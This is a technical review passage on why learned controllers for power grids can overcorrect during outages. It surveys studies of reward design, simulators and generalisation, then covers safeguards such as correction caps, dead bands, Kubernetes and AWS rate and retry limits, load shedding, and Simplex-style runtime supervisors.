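### Why outages are hard to train for

An operator's records cover years of normal operation but very few serious outages. They also show only the corrections that people made at the time, so a controller cannot learn from them what a different correction would have done.

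Engineers face a similar gap without machine learning. They study a range of conditions in advance and set boundaries for safe operation. If an event pushes the grid far beyond those boundaries, they largely don't know the remaining safety margins or a safe sequence of steps back to normal operation, according to Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen (2022) in *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery*. Their team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government lab, trained controllers to find such a sequence on a small simulated grid.

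A simulator can supply as many outages as training needs, but with some loss of realism. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, say that every cascade model simplifies the grid to some extent, and that adding detail slows training. In their simulator, a line never trips below its limit and always trips at 150 per cent of it. The chance rises steadily in between, so a line at 120 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of tripping.

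The simulator in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) trips only the most overloaded line at each step. It calculates power flows with a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power and voltage changes. Training in this simulator could not expose a policy to an overvoltage cascade like the one in Spain.

A controller can also be designed for the wrong timing. In the historical data that Zhou and colleagues cite, outages within a cascade came in batches, typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, so they design their controller to act between batches. In Spain, the large trips came only seconds apart.

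An outage also changes the system the controller acts on, so a response learned on the intact grid may be too strong afterwards. Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) warn in *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* that, even without a fault, a policy trained on a simplified model may be unstable on a more detailed one.

### Costs that matter only in an emergency

A realistic simulator does not help if the reward leaves out the harm that matters. Suppose a cooling controller earns reward only for saving energy. Keeping a spare pump running uses energy every day and helps only when another pump fails. If no pump fails during training, the policy learns to switch the spare off.

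A reward can also include an emergency cost but give it too little weight. At each step of a cascade, Zhou and colleagues subtract

100(1 − e^(−0.01N)) + (share of remaining demand lost)

where N is the number of lines that have just failed. They also subtract 1 if the cascade continues, a smaller amount if the controller disconnects a line on purpose, and 100 if the power-flow calculation fails. One failed line therefore costs 0.995 points, while losing 90 per cent of demand costs 0.9. By this measure, cutting off nine-tenths of customers is slightly better than losing one line.

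Zhou and colleagues intended the length of the cascade, the number of failed lines and the lost demand to have similar weights in the reward. They tested the trained policy on 1,000 simulated cascades in a standard test grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The policy clearly reduced the number of failed lines but reduced lost demand only slightly, which they attribute to lost demand contributing less to the reward. An operator who tested the policy on ordinary days would not have noticed this difference, because no lines fail and no customers lose power on those days.

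Sami and colleagues add a bonus of 0.5 when a cascade stops, but this doesn't encourage the policy to stop it early, as they intended. Every simulated cascade stops eventually, and they don't discount later rewards, so the policy gets the same bonus whenever the cascade stops. Zhou and colleagues subtract one point for each further step, which does favour an early stop.

### Frequency control on a simplified British grid

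*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results. The controller it describes changes the admittance of power lines, which is how easily current flows through them. It acts only once after each line fault. A neural network uses the state of the grid and the location of the fault to decide which of the remaining lines to adjust and by how much.

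The test grid is a simplified model of the British network with 54 buses and 114 lines. Park and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the 105 lines whose failure would not split the grid. They measured the disturbance as the average over ten seconds of

mean(ω²) − (mean ω)²

where ω is the deviation from the normal frequency at each bus, and the means give more weight to buses with more inertia. Compared with taking no action, the controller reduced this quantity by about 53 per cent on average. Since the quantity is squared, a 53 per cent reduction for one fault means that the typical difference in frequency between buses falls by about 31 per cent.

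The controller mostly left minor faults alone, and it made one of them slightly worse. This restraint depended partly on a penalty in the reward for adjusting many lines. The reward divides the improvement by

1 + 0.05 × (number of lines adjusted)

When Park and colleagues tried values smaller than 0.05, the controller intervened too much after minor faults. With larger values, it stopped acting. The reward also includes a small fixed bonus when the disturbance does not change, which discourages pointless adjustments. An engineer can choose both numbers by testing them on known faults, but the best values for those faults may not suit other kinds.

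The formula for the disturbance also gives zero when frequency falls by the same amount everywhere, because its two terms cancel. This matters little when a line fails, because total generation still matches demand. But when a power station fails, frequency falls across the whole grid, and this reward would give the controller no credit for correcting the shared part of the fall.

Park and colleagues trained the controller on the same 105 faults that they used to score it, so the 53 per cent figure measures how well it learned those faults, not how it would handle others. The evaluation did test extrapolation in time to a small extent, because it covered ten seconds after each fault, while training measured only the first two. The method also reduced the disturbance by about 55 per cent on a second, artificial grid with more uniform equipment.

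Another of their experiments gives some indication of how losing equipment might affect a controller. They trained a controller with regulators on every line, then let it use the regulators on only five. It did slightly worse than a version trained from the start with those five. The difference was small, but a real outage could also disable some of the regulators that a controller had learned to rely on.

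Park and colleagues have not tested faults on several lines at once, because training on so many combinations takes a lot of computation. They have also not shown that the method works on a full-scale grid, or fully validated it with existing dispatch systems.

### New cascades on a familiar grid

In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) tested their controller on cases kept separate from training. Like BCOOLER, the controller combines learned prediction with search. A neural network predicts how a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines will change over the next five steps after each available action. The controller can do nothing, shift output between generators or reconnect a line. It takes the action with the safest predicted outcome, then measures the grid and predicts again.

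They replayed each of 2,860 states of a damaged grid with several actions, keeping everything else the same. They used 1,996 of these states to train the network and the rest for validation and testing. Unlike operating records, the replays gave the network a direct comparison between corrections to the same fault.

The test consisted of 90 new episodes, each starting with the failure of one or two lines. The grid failed in 48 of them without control and in 11 under the learned controller. It still failed in 10 under a planner that used the simulator itself to look ahead. In five episodes, the grid failed during the initial outage, before any controller could act.

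In the other 42 episodes, the grid survived without control, and the learned controller never caused it to fail. This is direct evidence against harmful overcorrection, but with only 42 episodes, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 7 per cent, by the calculation for failure-free tests in the previous section.

The network's predictions were less accurate than these results suggest. In one episode, the busiest line was far above its limit. Reconnecting another line would bring the highest loading over the next five steps down to 87 per cent of the limit, while doing nothing would leave it at 176 per cent. The network predicted 173 per cent for reconnecting and 177 per cent for doing nothing. It ranked reconnection first, but only by about one percentage point over the next-best action. Measuring again after every action helps the controller recover from such errors,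 as long as the first choice is not too harmful.

The test episodes were new, but they came from the same grid and the same kinds of fault as the training data. Liu and Tian say their results do not establish how the controller would perform outside the training distribution, or with measurement errors and communication delays.

### When the correction enlarged the cascade

Sami and colleagues found that some learned controllers made outages worse. The researchers simulated 500 cascades on each of three test grids, each starting with the failure of two random lines, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. At each step the controller could either do nothing or disconnect another line to redirect power away from overloaded ones.

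The study compared deep Q-network (DQN), advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) training algorithms. Each also had a graph version, which received a map of how the lines connect as an additional input. All six policies reduced the average cascade size compared with no control on the 39-bus and 57-bus grids, but only one did so on the 118-bus grid.

| Control on the 118-bus grid | Average lines lost | Lost load compared with no control |
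|---|---|---|
| None | 102.3 | – |
| DQN | 107.4 | +6.4% |
| Graph DQN | 105.9 | +3.5% |
| A2C | 115.8 | +7.3% |
| Graph A2C | 106.7 | −2.1% |
| PPO | 104.4 | −2.1% |
| Graph PPO | 87.4 | −4.8% |
| Random switching | 128.9 | +20.4% |
| Hand-written rule | 152.8 | +23.9% |

The number of lines lost includes those that the controller disconnected on purpose, so a larger number does not always mean that more customers lost power. With Graph A2C and PPO, the grid lost more lines than with no control but slightly less load. The other three policies that enlarged the cascade also increased the lost load, so their corrections clearly did more harm than good.

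The hand-written rule did worst. It repeatedly disconnected the line with the smallest estimated effect on the others. Engineers can easily understand this rule, but using it led to the loss of about 50 per cent more lines than doing nothing. Sami and colleagues used it as a simple baseline, so it is not the best protection that engineers could design.

The best policy, graph PPO, reduced the number of lost lines by 16 to 21 per cent on the smaller grids and 15 per cent on the largest. It reduced lost load by 25 to 28 per cent on the smaller grids but only 5 per cent on the largest. Every policy trained on 400 cascades on every grid, although the largest grid has 186 lines to choose from and the smallest has 46. The weaker policies may have failed on the largest grid because they needed more training. An operator could not have predicted that failure from their success on the smaller grids.

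### Outages left out of training

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to an unfamiliar outage. Neural networks learned to copy expert programs that reroute power by switching equipment inside substations. The training data covered the complete grid and versions with one of six lines missing. The unfamiliar cases came from versions with one of two other lines missing.

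The study compared a plain network, which receives all readings as one long list, with several graph networks, which follow the grid's connections. The table includes the better of the two main graph designs. In the table's results for matching the expert's action, the familiar cases also include the complete grid.

| Result | Familiar cases | Outages left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network matches the expert's action | 76.6% | 34.7% |
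| Graph network matches the expert's action | 78.5% | 65.1% |
| Days completed with plain network | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Days completed with graph network | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Days completed with the best expert program | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Days completed with no control | 46.6% | 54.2% |

The plain network chose the expert's action less than half as often when the outage was new, but the share of days that the grid completed fell by less than three percentage points. The drop was small partly because the new outages were easier. Without any control, the grid completed more days under them than under the familiar ones. The plain network's shortfall against the best expert program grew from 6.1 to 9.3 points. The graph network's shortfall grew only from 4.6 to 5.1 points, an increase that is small compared with the variation between runs.

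A network's action can differ from the expert's and still keep the grid running. Judging the network by how often it matches the expert therefore overstates the danger, although counting only completed days misses some of it. Some runs still failed because of a single wrong action.

The difference between the networks probably comes from how they handle a missing line. The plain network has separate inputs for each line, so it never learned what to do when the readings for those two lines drop to zero. A graph network applies the same calculation throughout the grid, so what it learns from losing one line can carry over to another. When the researchers trained a graph network on the two outages left out of the original training, it matched the expert in 80.7 per cent of cases and completed 92.7 per cent of days. The original networks therefore mainly lacked examples of those outages.

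### Larger and unfamiliar grids

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on power grids, shows how difficult the task can be even before an unfamiliar outage occurs. Standard PPO reached an average survival rate of 74 per cent on a 14-bus grid, but only 4 to 7 per cent on the 36-bus and 118-bus grids. Modified versions of the tested algorithms did better, reaching up to 99 per cent on the small grid, but none exceeded 29 per cent on the larger ones.

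*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports much better results on larger grids. The controller trained on a 14-bus grid, then ran a different grid without retraining. Over 20 episodes it lasted an average of 190 steps, which the paper describes as near-full survival. The busiest line averaged 84 per cent of its limit. A safety filter blocked the controller's actions only once in every ten episodes.

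The same controller and a simpler version without the filter or two-level design both lasted an average of 200 steps on a large transmission grid. Loading on the busiest line averaged 88 per cent for the simpler version and 87 per cent for the full one. This is good evidence that a controller can work on a grid it has never seen. The paper attributes this to its special design, but the test was too easy to show that, because every version survived. The scenarios also differ from those in *RL2Grid*, so the gap between the two sets of results may reflect the difficulty of the tests as much as the quality of the controllers.

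### Unfamiliar measurements

A learned controller can receive unfamiliar measurements even when the grid is in a familiar state. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) presents tests for this case. The tests change the readings that a controller receives in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator, without changing the simulated grid.

The simplest test imitates broken sensors. At random moments, a program picks one reading of generation, demand or power flow. In a fifth of cases it replaces the reading with zero, and otherwise it multiplies the reading by a random error. Each fault lasts for six steps on average, or 30 minutes. A second test looks for the most harmful small errors. The program moves each reading slightly up and down and records how much the controller's preference for its best action changes:

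slope = [L(s + 0.01) − L(s − 0.01)] / 0.02

Here, s is the reading and L is the value the controller gives to the action. The program then shifts all the readings by up to 10 per cent in the directions that make the best action look worse. Tjhay and colleagues chose this limit because earlier research suggests that the software for checking grid measurements cannot detect smaller changes. In a third test, a program uses reinforcement learning to find when such errors would do the most damage.

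In the two-unit network from the previous section, a small sensor error can reverse the correction. For a fault of 8, the network applies a correction of 17 − 2 × 8 = 1. If the sensor reads 10 per cent too high, the network receives 8.8 and applies a correction of −0.6. A rule that caps the correction at 9 would apply 9 in both cases.

Tjhay and colleagues compare the controller's actions and rewards with and without the errors, and count how many steps pass before the grid fails. They also divide the total reward by the number of actions, because a controller that keeps the grid running may still take many unnecessary and costly actions. They report that the tests revealed weaknesses in the controller. The second and third tests represent deliberate attacks, so they measure how badly a controller can be misled. Random sensor faults better show how a controller would behave in an ordinary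 outage.

When a learned controller only recommends actions, an operator can reject them. This helps only if the operator has other information, since one who relies on the same false readings as the controller may well agree with the recommendation.

### Learned control compared with model-based control

Most of these studies compare a learned controller with no control or with a simple rule. Nadeem and colleagues made a harder comparison between two controllers they designed to damp swings in grids that get more than 60 per cent of their power from wind and solar. They trained one by reinforcement learning and calculated the other's gains from equations that describe the grid.

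The table shows how far the average frequency on a nine-bus grid moved, converted to hertz, after three sudden disturbances. The power plants' existing controls were active in every case.

| Disturbance | Existing controls only | With model-based control | With learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises by 70% | 0.90 Hz | 0.24 Hz | 0.22 Hz |
| Demand falls by 50% | 0.78 Hz | 0.22 Hz | 0.23 Hz |
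| Demand rises by 60%, sunlight falls by 10% | 1.14 Hz | 0.16 Hz | 0.17 Hz |

The two controllers performed almost equally well after a 70 per cent jump in demand, and both also damped the swings after a short circuit on one line. This is encouraging for learned control because the jump was a much larger disturbance than those in training, where each episode started within 5 per cent of normal conditions. The learned controller may have done well because reinforcement learning had to find a set of fixed gains, which make the correction grow in proportion to the error. Xu and colleagues found that neural networks extrapolate well when the correct response is linear.

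The evidence from the larger, 39-bus grid is weaker because demand there changed by only 0.1 to 4 per cent, which is far from an emergency.

The main difference is that the model-based controller has a proof that the modelled grid returns to a steady state after a disturbance, provided its design calculation has a solution, while the learned controller has no such proof. Training the learned controller for the smaller grid also took more than six hours, compared with about two seconds for the model-based design.

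Nadeem and colleagues see an advantage for learned control when the grid changes, because the model-based design needs accurate equations and engineers must recalculate it after any large change. But the learned controller also depends on those equations, though less visibly, because it was trained on a simulation of the same grid. If an outage removes a major line, neither the proof nor the training describes the grid any longer. An engineer with a correct model of the smaller grid could then recalculate the gains in seconds, while retraining would take hours.

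Neither design accounts for communication delays, although both controllers use measurements from the whole grid. Such delays could cause either controller to overshoot on a real grid after performing well in these simulations.

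## Limits on the size and speed of corrections

Engineers can limit the damage from an overshoot by restricting how large the controller's corrections are, how quickly they follow one another and how much equipment they affect. This does not require knowing how the controller chooses its actions, so the same restrictions work on a written rule, a learned policy or a person.

### Caps and dead bands

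A cap limits the size of a single correction. In the earlier equation, e[t+1] = e[t] − k·e[t−d], a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two steps turned a shortage of 10 into growing swings. Suppose a cap now keeps the controller from changing the error by more than 2 per step.

A dead band is a range of errors that the controller ignores. The table gives results for a cap of 2, a dead band covering errors of 4 or less in either direction, and both together.

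| Step | Cap only | Dead band only | Cap and dead band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | −6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | −14.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −14.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −9.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | −3.6 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −3.6 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| 11 | −2.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 13 | 2.0 | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 3.6 | −22.9 | 0.0 |
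| 15 | 3.6 | −30.9 | 0.0 |

With the cap alone, the shortage reaches zero at step 7, but corrections for earlier shortages are still arriving. The error then swings between a surplus and a shortage of 3.6 every ten steps, forever. The loop is still unstable because the gain is above the limit of 0.618, so small errors grow until the cap stops them.

The cap does bound the harm. Once the error crosses zero, outdated corrections keep arriving for at most d more steps. If C is the cap, the overshoot is therefore less than

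(d + 1) × C

or 6 in this example, however large the original shortage was. This holds for any gain and any controller, learned or written, as long as it corrects in the right direction. The two-unit network from the section on guarantees applied a correction of −3 to a fault of 10. A cap of 2 would reduce that to −2, which still makes the fault worse, only more slowly.

The dead band alone barely helps, because the swings soon grow far beyond it. Adding the cap makes the dead band work, because the capped swings are small enough to fit inside it. A dead band of 1 would be too narrow, since it would cover only readings of zero in the capped run, and the oscillation would continue unchanged.

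However, small errors remain. The controller would never correct a shortage of 3, and a run that starts with a shortage of 9 settles at a surplus of 1. The final zero in the table depends on the starting value.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, has an autoscaler that changes the number of copies of a program. The autoscaler has a dead band. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains that by default it makes no change while the measured load is within 10 per cent of the target. If 100 copies are running with load 7 per cent above the target, the autoscaler's formula calls for 107 copies, but the number stays at 100. Kubernetes' *Configurable tolerance for HPA* uses this example to argue that engineers should be able to choose a different band for each program.

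### Waiting periods and rate limits

A waiting period makes a controller wait until a reading has lasted for some time before acting on it. The Kubernetes autoscaler recalculates every 15 seconds how many copies of an application to run, but before removing any, it uses the highest recommendation from the last five minutes. This keeps it from removing copies during a brief lull and then having to start them again. The drawback is that unneeded copies keep running for five minutes after every real fall in demand.

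A waiting period only delays a wrong correction. After five minutes of low readings, the default settings let the autoscaler remove all copies above the configured minimum at once. If a database fails and leaves the servers in front of it idle, engineers may not be able to repair the database before the autoscaler removes those servers.

A rate limit restricts the total change over a period, so it would slow that removal. With a limit of 10 per cent a minute, 80 copies fall to 72 in the first minute. The default limit on adding copies is much looser. Every 15 seconds, the autoscaler may double the number of copies or add four, whichever is more. Four doublings could take ten copies to 160 in a minute, so this limit would not prevent most overshoots.

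When Kubernetes calculates whether to add copies because of processor load, it also counts copies that are still starting, and treats them as using no processor time. In the first section's example, ten servers ran at 90 per cent against a target of 60, and the autoscaler requested five more. Counting the five new servers at zero brings the average to exactly 60 per cent, so the autoscaler requests no more while they start. This compensates for the delay without slowing the first correction.

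### Anti-windup

Caps can cause integral windup in PID controllers, just as the fully open valve did in the earlier example of a broken chiller.

Anti-windup stops the running total of past error from growing while the controller's output is at a limit. It would have let that valve start to close as soon as the room fell below its target. An engineer who adds a cap has to apply anti-windup to the cap too, or the total will grow whenever the cap holds a correction back.

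The controller therefore has to detect when its output has reached a limit. This is harder if a learned policy sets a target and a separate controller drives the valve, because the policy may not receive the valve's position. Anti-windup also discards some of the accumulated error, which can make the controller slower to correct any error that remains once its output is no longer at the limit.

### Retry budgets, random delays and circuit breakers

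A retry budget limits how many extra requests a client can send. In the software libraries that programs use to call AWS services, each client starts with 500 tokens, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. A retry after a temporary error uses 14 tokens, which the client gets back if the retry succeeds. A call that succeeds on the first attempt adds one token. A client without enough tokens reports the error instead of retrying, but it can always make first attempts.

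AWS raised the price of such a retry from 5 tokens to 14 in an optional update in May 2026, and AWS gives 10 November 2026 as the date when the update becomes the default. The effect can be worked out for the earlier overload example, in which clients make 80 calls a second and the service can process 100 attempts. When overloaded, it returns only 60 useful answers a second. Once the budget is empty, clients can spend tokens only as fast as they earn them. If c is the price, r the number of retries per second and q the share of attempts that succeed, then

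r × c × (1 − q) = 80q, where q = 60 / (80 + r)

At the old price, r is about 23 and the service receives 103 attempts a second, just enough to sustain the overload. At the new price, r is about 11 and the service receives 91 attempts a second, so the queue drains.

The cost is that some calls fail that another retry would have saved. AWS says that, with three attempts per call, the budget starts to drain when about 22 per cent of requests have sustained failures. This matches a calculation in which every attempt fails independently with probability p:

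14p²(1 + p) = 1 − p

If failures cluster, so that an affected call fails all three times, that call uses 28 tokens and the budget starts to drain at a failure rate of only 3.4 per cent.

A budget does not prevent clients from retrying at the same moment. The AWS libraries therefore wait for

random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base delay × 2ⁿ)

where n is zero for the first retry and rises by one each time. The base delay is 50 milliseconds after a temporary error and one second if the service has asked the client to slow down. If 1,000 clients fail together, their first retries after a temporary error spread over 50 milliseconds. Random delay costs some time and does not reduce the number of retries.

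*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends similar delays for scheduled jobs, but says each server should use the same delay every time. An overload then recurs in a pattern that engineers can recognise.

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once failures pass a threshold. This breaks the retry loop completely, but it can make a partial outage worse by blocking calls that would have succeeded. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, which recommends token budgets instead, circuit breakers are also hard to test because they switch a system between two modes, and they can considerably lengthen recovery.

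A gentler version of the circuit breaker blocks only retries. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this version with 100 clients and found that breakers began to trip at about half the intended failure rate. Each client judged the service from its own small sample of calls, so some clients saw far more failures than the average. At high failure rates the breaker added no load, while the token budget still added some. The simulated service failed calls at a fixed rate regardless of load, so the results show how many retries each method sends but not whether an overloaded service would recover.

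### Load shedding

Load shedding reduces load directly, so it can end an overload regardless of what is sustaining it, but it does this by refusing some people's requests.

Engineers can choose which work a limit delays. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that when AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, was short of capacity during the October 2025 outage, engineers held back background work to prioritize requests that needed an immediate answer. The limits on starting new virtual machines lasted much longer than the fault they addressed. The system that manages the physical servers had recovered by 5:28 am, but engineers began relaxing the limits only at 11:23 am and removed the last of them by 1:50 pm.

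AWS plans to set some of its limits by the length of the waiting queue, so that they tighten as work builds up. A fixed limit can be wrong from the start. GitHub's engineers set a fixed limit slightly too high on 26 August 2026. GitHub plans to add a circuit breaker that reduces incoming work at the first signs of database stress. It also reports that better overload protection for Git, its version-control service, let it serve 6.4 per cent more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78 per cent.

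### Limits on removing capacity

Automatic health checks can take servers out of service faster than the remaining ones can absorb the load. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 850. If two fail their checks, the other eight receive about 106 each, become overloaded and start to fail their checks too. Nolan (2022), in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks*, calls this the "Laser of Death", because the load balancer concentrates traffic on whichever servers still appear healthy.

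Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, ignores health checks and spreads requests across all servers if the share marked healthy falls below a threshold. In the example, nine servers can carry the load but eight cannot, so a threshold of 50 per cent would not stop the overload from starting. Envoy would use all ten servers again once fewer than half were marked healthy, but some requests would then go to servers that really are broken.

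Kubernetes applies a similar limit when it moves programs off servers that have stopped responding. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* says that if 55 per cent of the servers in a zone are not ready, Kubernetes treats the whole zone as unhealthy. Huawei Cloud's *Large Cluster Threshold* explains that it then slows the removals, or stops them in clusters of up to 50 servers. This makes sense because a single server that stops responding has probably failed, but when half a zone stops responding, the network is a more likely cause, and moving every program would not repair it.

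AWS's velocity control will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. In October 2025, engineers switched automatic failover off for more than four hours, until 2:09 pm, so load balancers could not automatically fail over from real faults during that time. With the limit, failover could stay on for isolated faults, and a false alarm would do limited damage. But if a whole zone failed, the limit could keep some traffic going to it. AWS has not published the limit's value.

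### Static stability and partitions

A statically stable system keeps working in its last good state, without any new control action, when something it depends on fails. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones* contrasts this with launching replacement servers after a zone fails, which relies on complex software when that software is most likely to be impaired.

The alternative is to have the replacements already running. With n zones, the other n − 1 must be able to carry the full load if one fails, so the extra capacity is

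1 / (n − 1)

of what the load requires. This is 50 per cent for three zones and 25 per cent for five.

The October 2025 outage tested static stability on a large scale, and the virtual machines that were already running kept working. But a last good state can expire, as the credentials of some Redshift machines did. A faulty controller can also destroy it, as the DNS clean-up did when it deleted DynamoDB's addresses.

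Velocity control, which limits harmful actions, works well with static stability, which makes some actions unnecessary. Suppose three zones can each carry half of a service's load. Removing one zone leaves just enough capacity, but wrongly removing a second leaves only half of what the service needs. If velocity control allowed the controller to remove only one zone, a false alarm could not make it remove more than the spare capacity.

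Partitions limit how far an error can spread. AWS updates EC2's software in different zones on different days, so a faulty update affects one zone first. It also keeps some traffic inside the zone where it started. If a request passes through N services and each can send it to any of three zones, the chance that it avoids a faulty zone is (2/3)ᴺ, or about 13 per cent for five services. If the request stays in one zone, the chance is about 67 per cent.

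Each zone then needs its own copy of the service, which makes the system more complex to run. On a power grid, a partition can also make corrections too strong, as in the earlier example of a grid that split in half.

### When a correction is urgent

The main objection to these limits is that they restrict urgently needed large corrections as well as overcorrections. In the example, the uncapped controller cuts the shortage from 10 to 2 by step 3, while the capped one still has a shortage of 8. With a shortage of 100, the capped controller would not eliminate it until step 52. If the shortage grows by more than 2 per step, the capped controller never eliminates it.

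This happens in practice. During GitHub's outage of 6 August 2026, internal rate limits slowed the recovery, and engineers had to raise them.

The objection does not rule out limits, but it does restrict their values. A cap has to be larger than the amount g by which the worst expected fault grows in each step. It must also be small enough that the overshoot stays within the margin M before equipment trips:

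g < C ≤ M / (d + 1)

If equipment trips at a surplus of 9 and the delay is two steps, the cap on each correction can be at most 3. That is enough for a fault that grows by 2 per step but not for one that grows by 4. In the second case, no cap is both low enough to avoid a trip and high enough to keep up with the fault, so the engineer has to shorten the delay or keep spare capacity running. The fault's growth rate, g, is hard to estimate because the worst fault may be one that nobody has seen.

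Engineers can also set different limits for increases and decreases. Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019) recommends that services handling critical web traffic add copies as fast as possible and remove them very slowly. One of its examples lets the number of copies grow tenfold each minute, then removes one copy every ten minutes. A service could go from one copy to 1,000 within three minutes and take almost a week to return. This suits a service where idle servers cost money but a shortage turns customers away. It is less useful on a power grid, where both a shortage and a surplus can disconnect equipment.

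Some limits come from measurements. To decide how long a client should wait for a reply, Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable share of false alarms, such as 0.1 per cent, and set the waiting time so that 99.9 per cent of normal replies arrive within it. If the waiting time is too short, a small slowdown can make clients retry every request and cause a full outage. Replies can take much longer during an outage than they did when engineers measured them, so even a carefully chosen waiting time may then be too short.

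### Separate limits and their sum

Even if each controller's correction is capped, their combined correction can be too large. Suppose four controllers, each with a gain of 0.2 and a cap of 2, respond to the same shortage of 10. Each orders a correction of 2, so the caps do not reduce the initial response. The first surplus reaches 15.6, as it did without caps, and the swings then settle at about 15 in each direction. Reducing each cap to 0.5 would restore the original combined limit of 2, but if three controllers failed, the fourth would correct shortages very slowly.

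Retry limits can multiply across layers. If a request passes through five layers of services and each makes up to three attempts, a failing database at the bottom can receive up to 3⁵, or 243, times the normal load. The Amazon Builders' Library therefore generally recommends retrying at only one layer.

Token budgets also weaken as the number of clients grows. Brooker divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With many clients, each made too few calls to empty its budget, and the service received almost as many retries as if there were no budget. AWS's budget has the same weakness because separate machines do not share it. In the overload example, with three attempts per call, the clients together would use about 700 tokens a second. A single client sending all the traffic would run out in less than a second, but 1,000 clients would start with a total of 500,000 tokens and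 could sustain the overload for about 12 minutes. Sharing one budget would fix this, but the clients would have to find and communicate with each other.

AWS's velocity control applies to each load balancer separately, so a false alarm that reached thousands of them could still remove a lot of capacity in total. The speed limit that Dutch grid operators proposed for individual units would have had a similar weakness, because the combined swing in power could grow with every new battery.

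A limit caps the total correction only if every individual correction has to pass through it. An overloaded service can reject excess retries as they arrive, however many clients send them. The Dutch grid has no point where excess corrections can be rejected, because each battery acts on it directly.

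## Supervisors and proofs for learned controllers

Runtime assurance adjusts the limit on a learned controller's corrections to the state of the system, whereas a fixed cap permits the same correction whether the system has plenty of spare capacity or almost none. A supervisor that engineers have checked sits between the controller and the equipment and passes on, changes or replaces each action.

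Engineers can build the supervisor without knowing how the learned controller chooses its actions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can then change the controller without repeating the safety proof, whereas test results go out of date with every retraining. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself, and do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute for it.

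### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common design. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. An advanced controller runs the system in normal operation and needs no guarantees. A trusted backup controller can stabilise the system and keep it safe, though perhaps less efficiently. A monitor switches between them.

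*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule for the monitor. The monitor predicts the state one step ahead under the advanced controller's action. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the action through unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's action.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states within the limit, because it contains only states from which the backup can still keep the system within the limit. In the cooling example from the section on guarantees, the supply air warmed by one degree a minute and the chiller took five minutes to start cooling. Suppose the air must stay below 32 °C and the chiller is the backup. Air at 30 °C is within the limit but outside the safe set, because it will reach 35 °C even if the chiller is started immediately. To keep the air within the limit,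 the chiller must be started before the air reaches 27 °C.

The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks once a minute and reads 26.5 °C, it predicts 27.5 °C at the next check, so it starts the chiller immediately and the air peaks at 31.5 °C. If it waited for a reading of 27.5 °C, the air would reach 32.5 °C.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two list-sorting programs, one slow but proven and the other fast but unproven. A simple check can confirm that the fast program's output is in order, and the slow program takes over if the check fails or time runs out. Control is harder because a monitor often cannot tell whether a command is correct. But it can reject any command that might make the system unstable and allow the rest, even if some are poor choices.

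His example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A backup can therefore be more complex than a short if-then rule, as long as engineers understand it well.

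The backup also has to be available when the monitor switches to it. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault on an agreed list. For instance, if a learned controller and its backup share a computer, a runaway calculation in the controller must not use up the backup's processor time.

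### Finding the safe set

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it as a formula or a map, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the set. For complicated systems, the calculation may be impractical, and the methods that do work often leave out many safe states.

The alternative is to simulate the backup controller at every step. If the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe, the current state is safe too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for learned controllers, describes a stricter version that analyses the plant's future behaviour within the time available for each decision.

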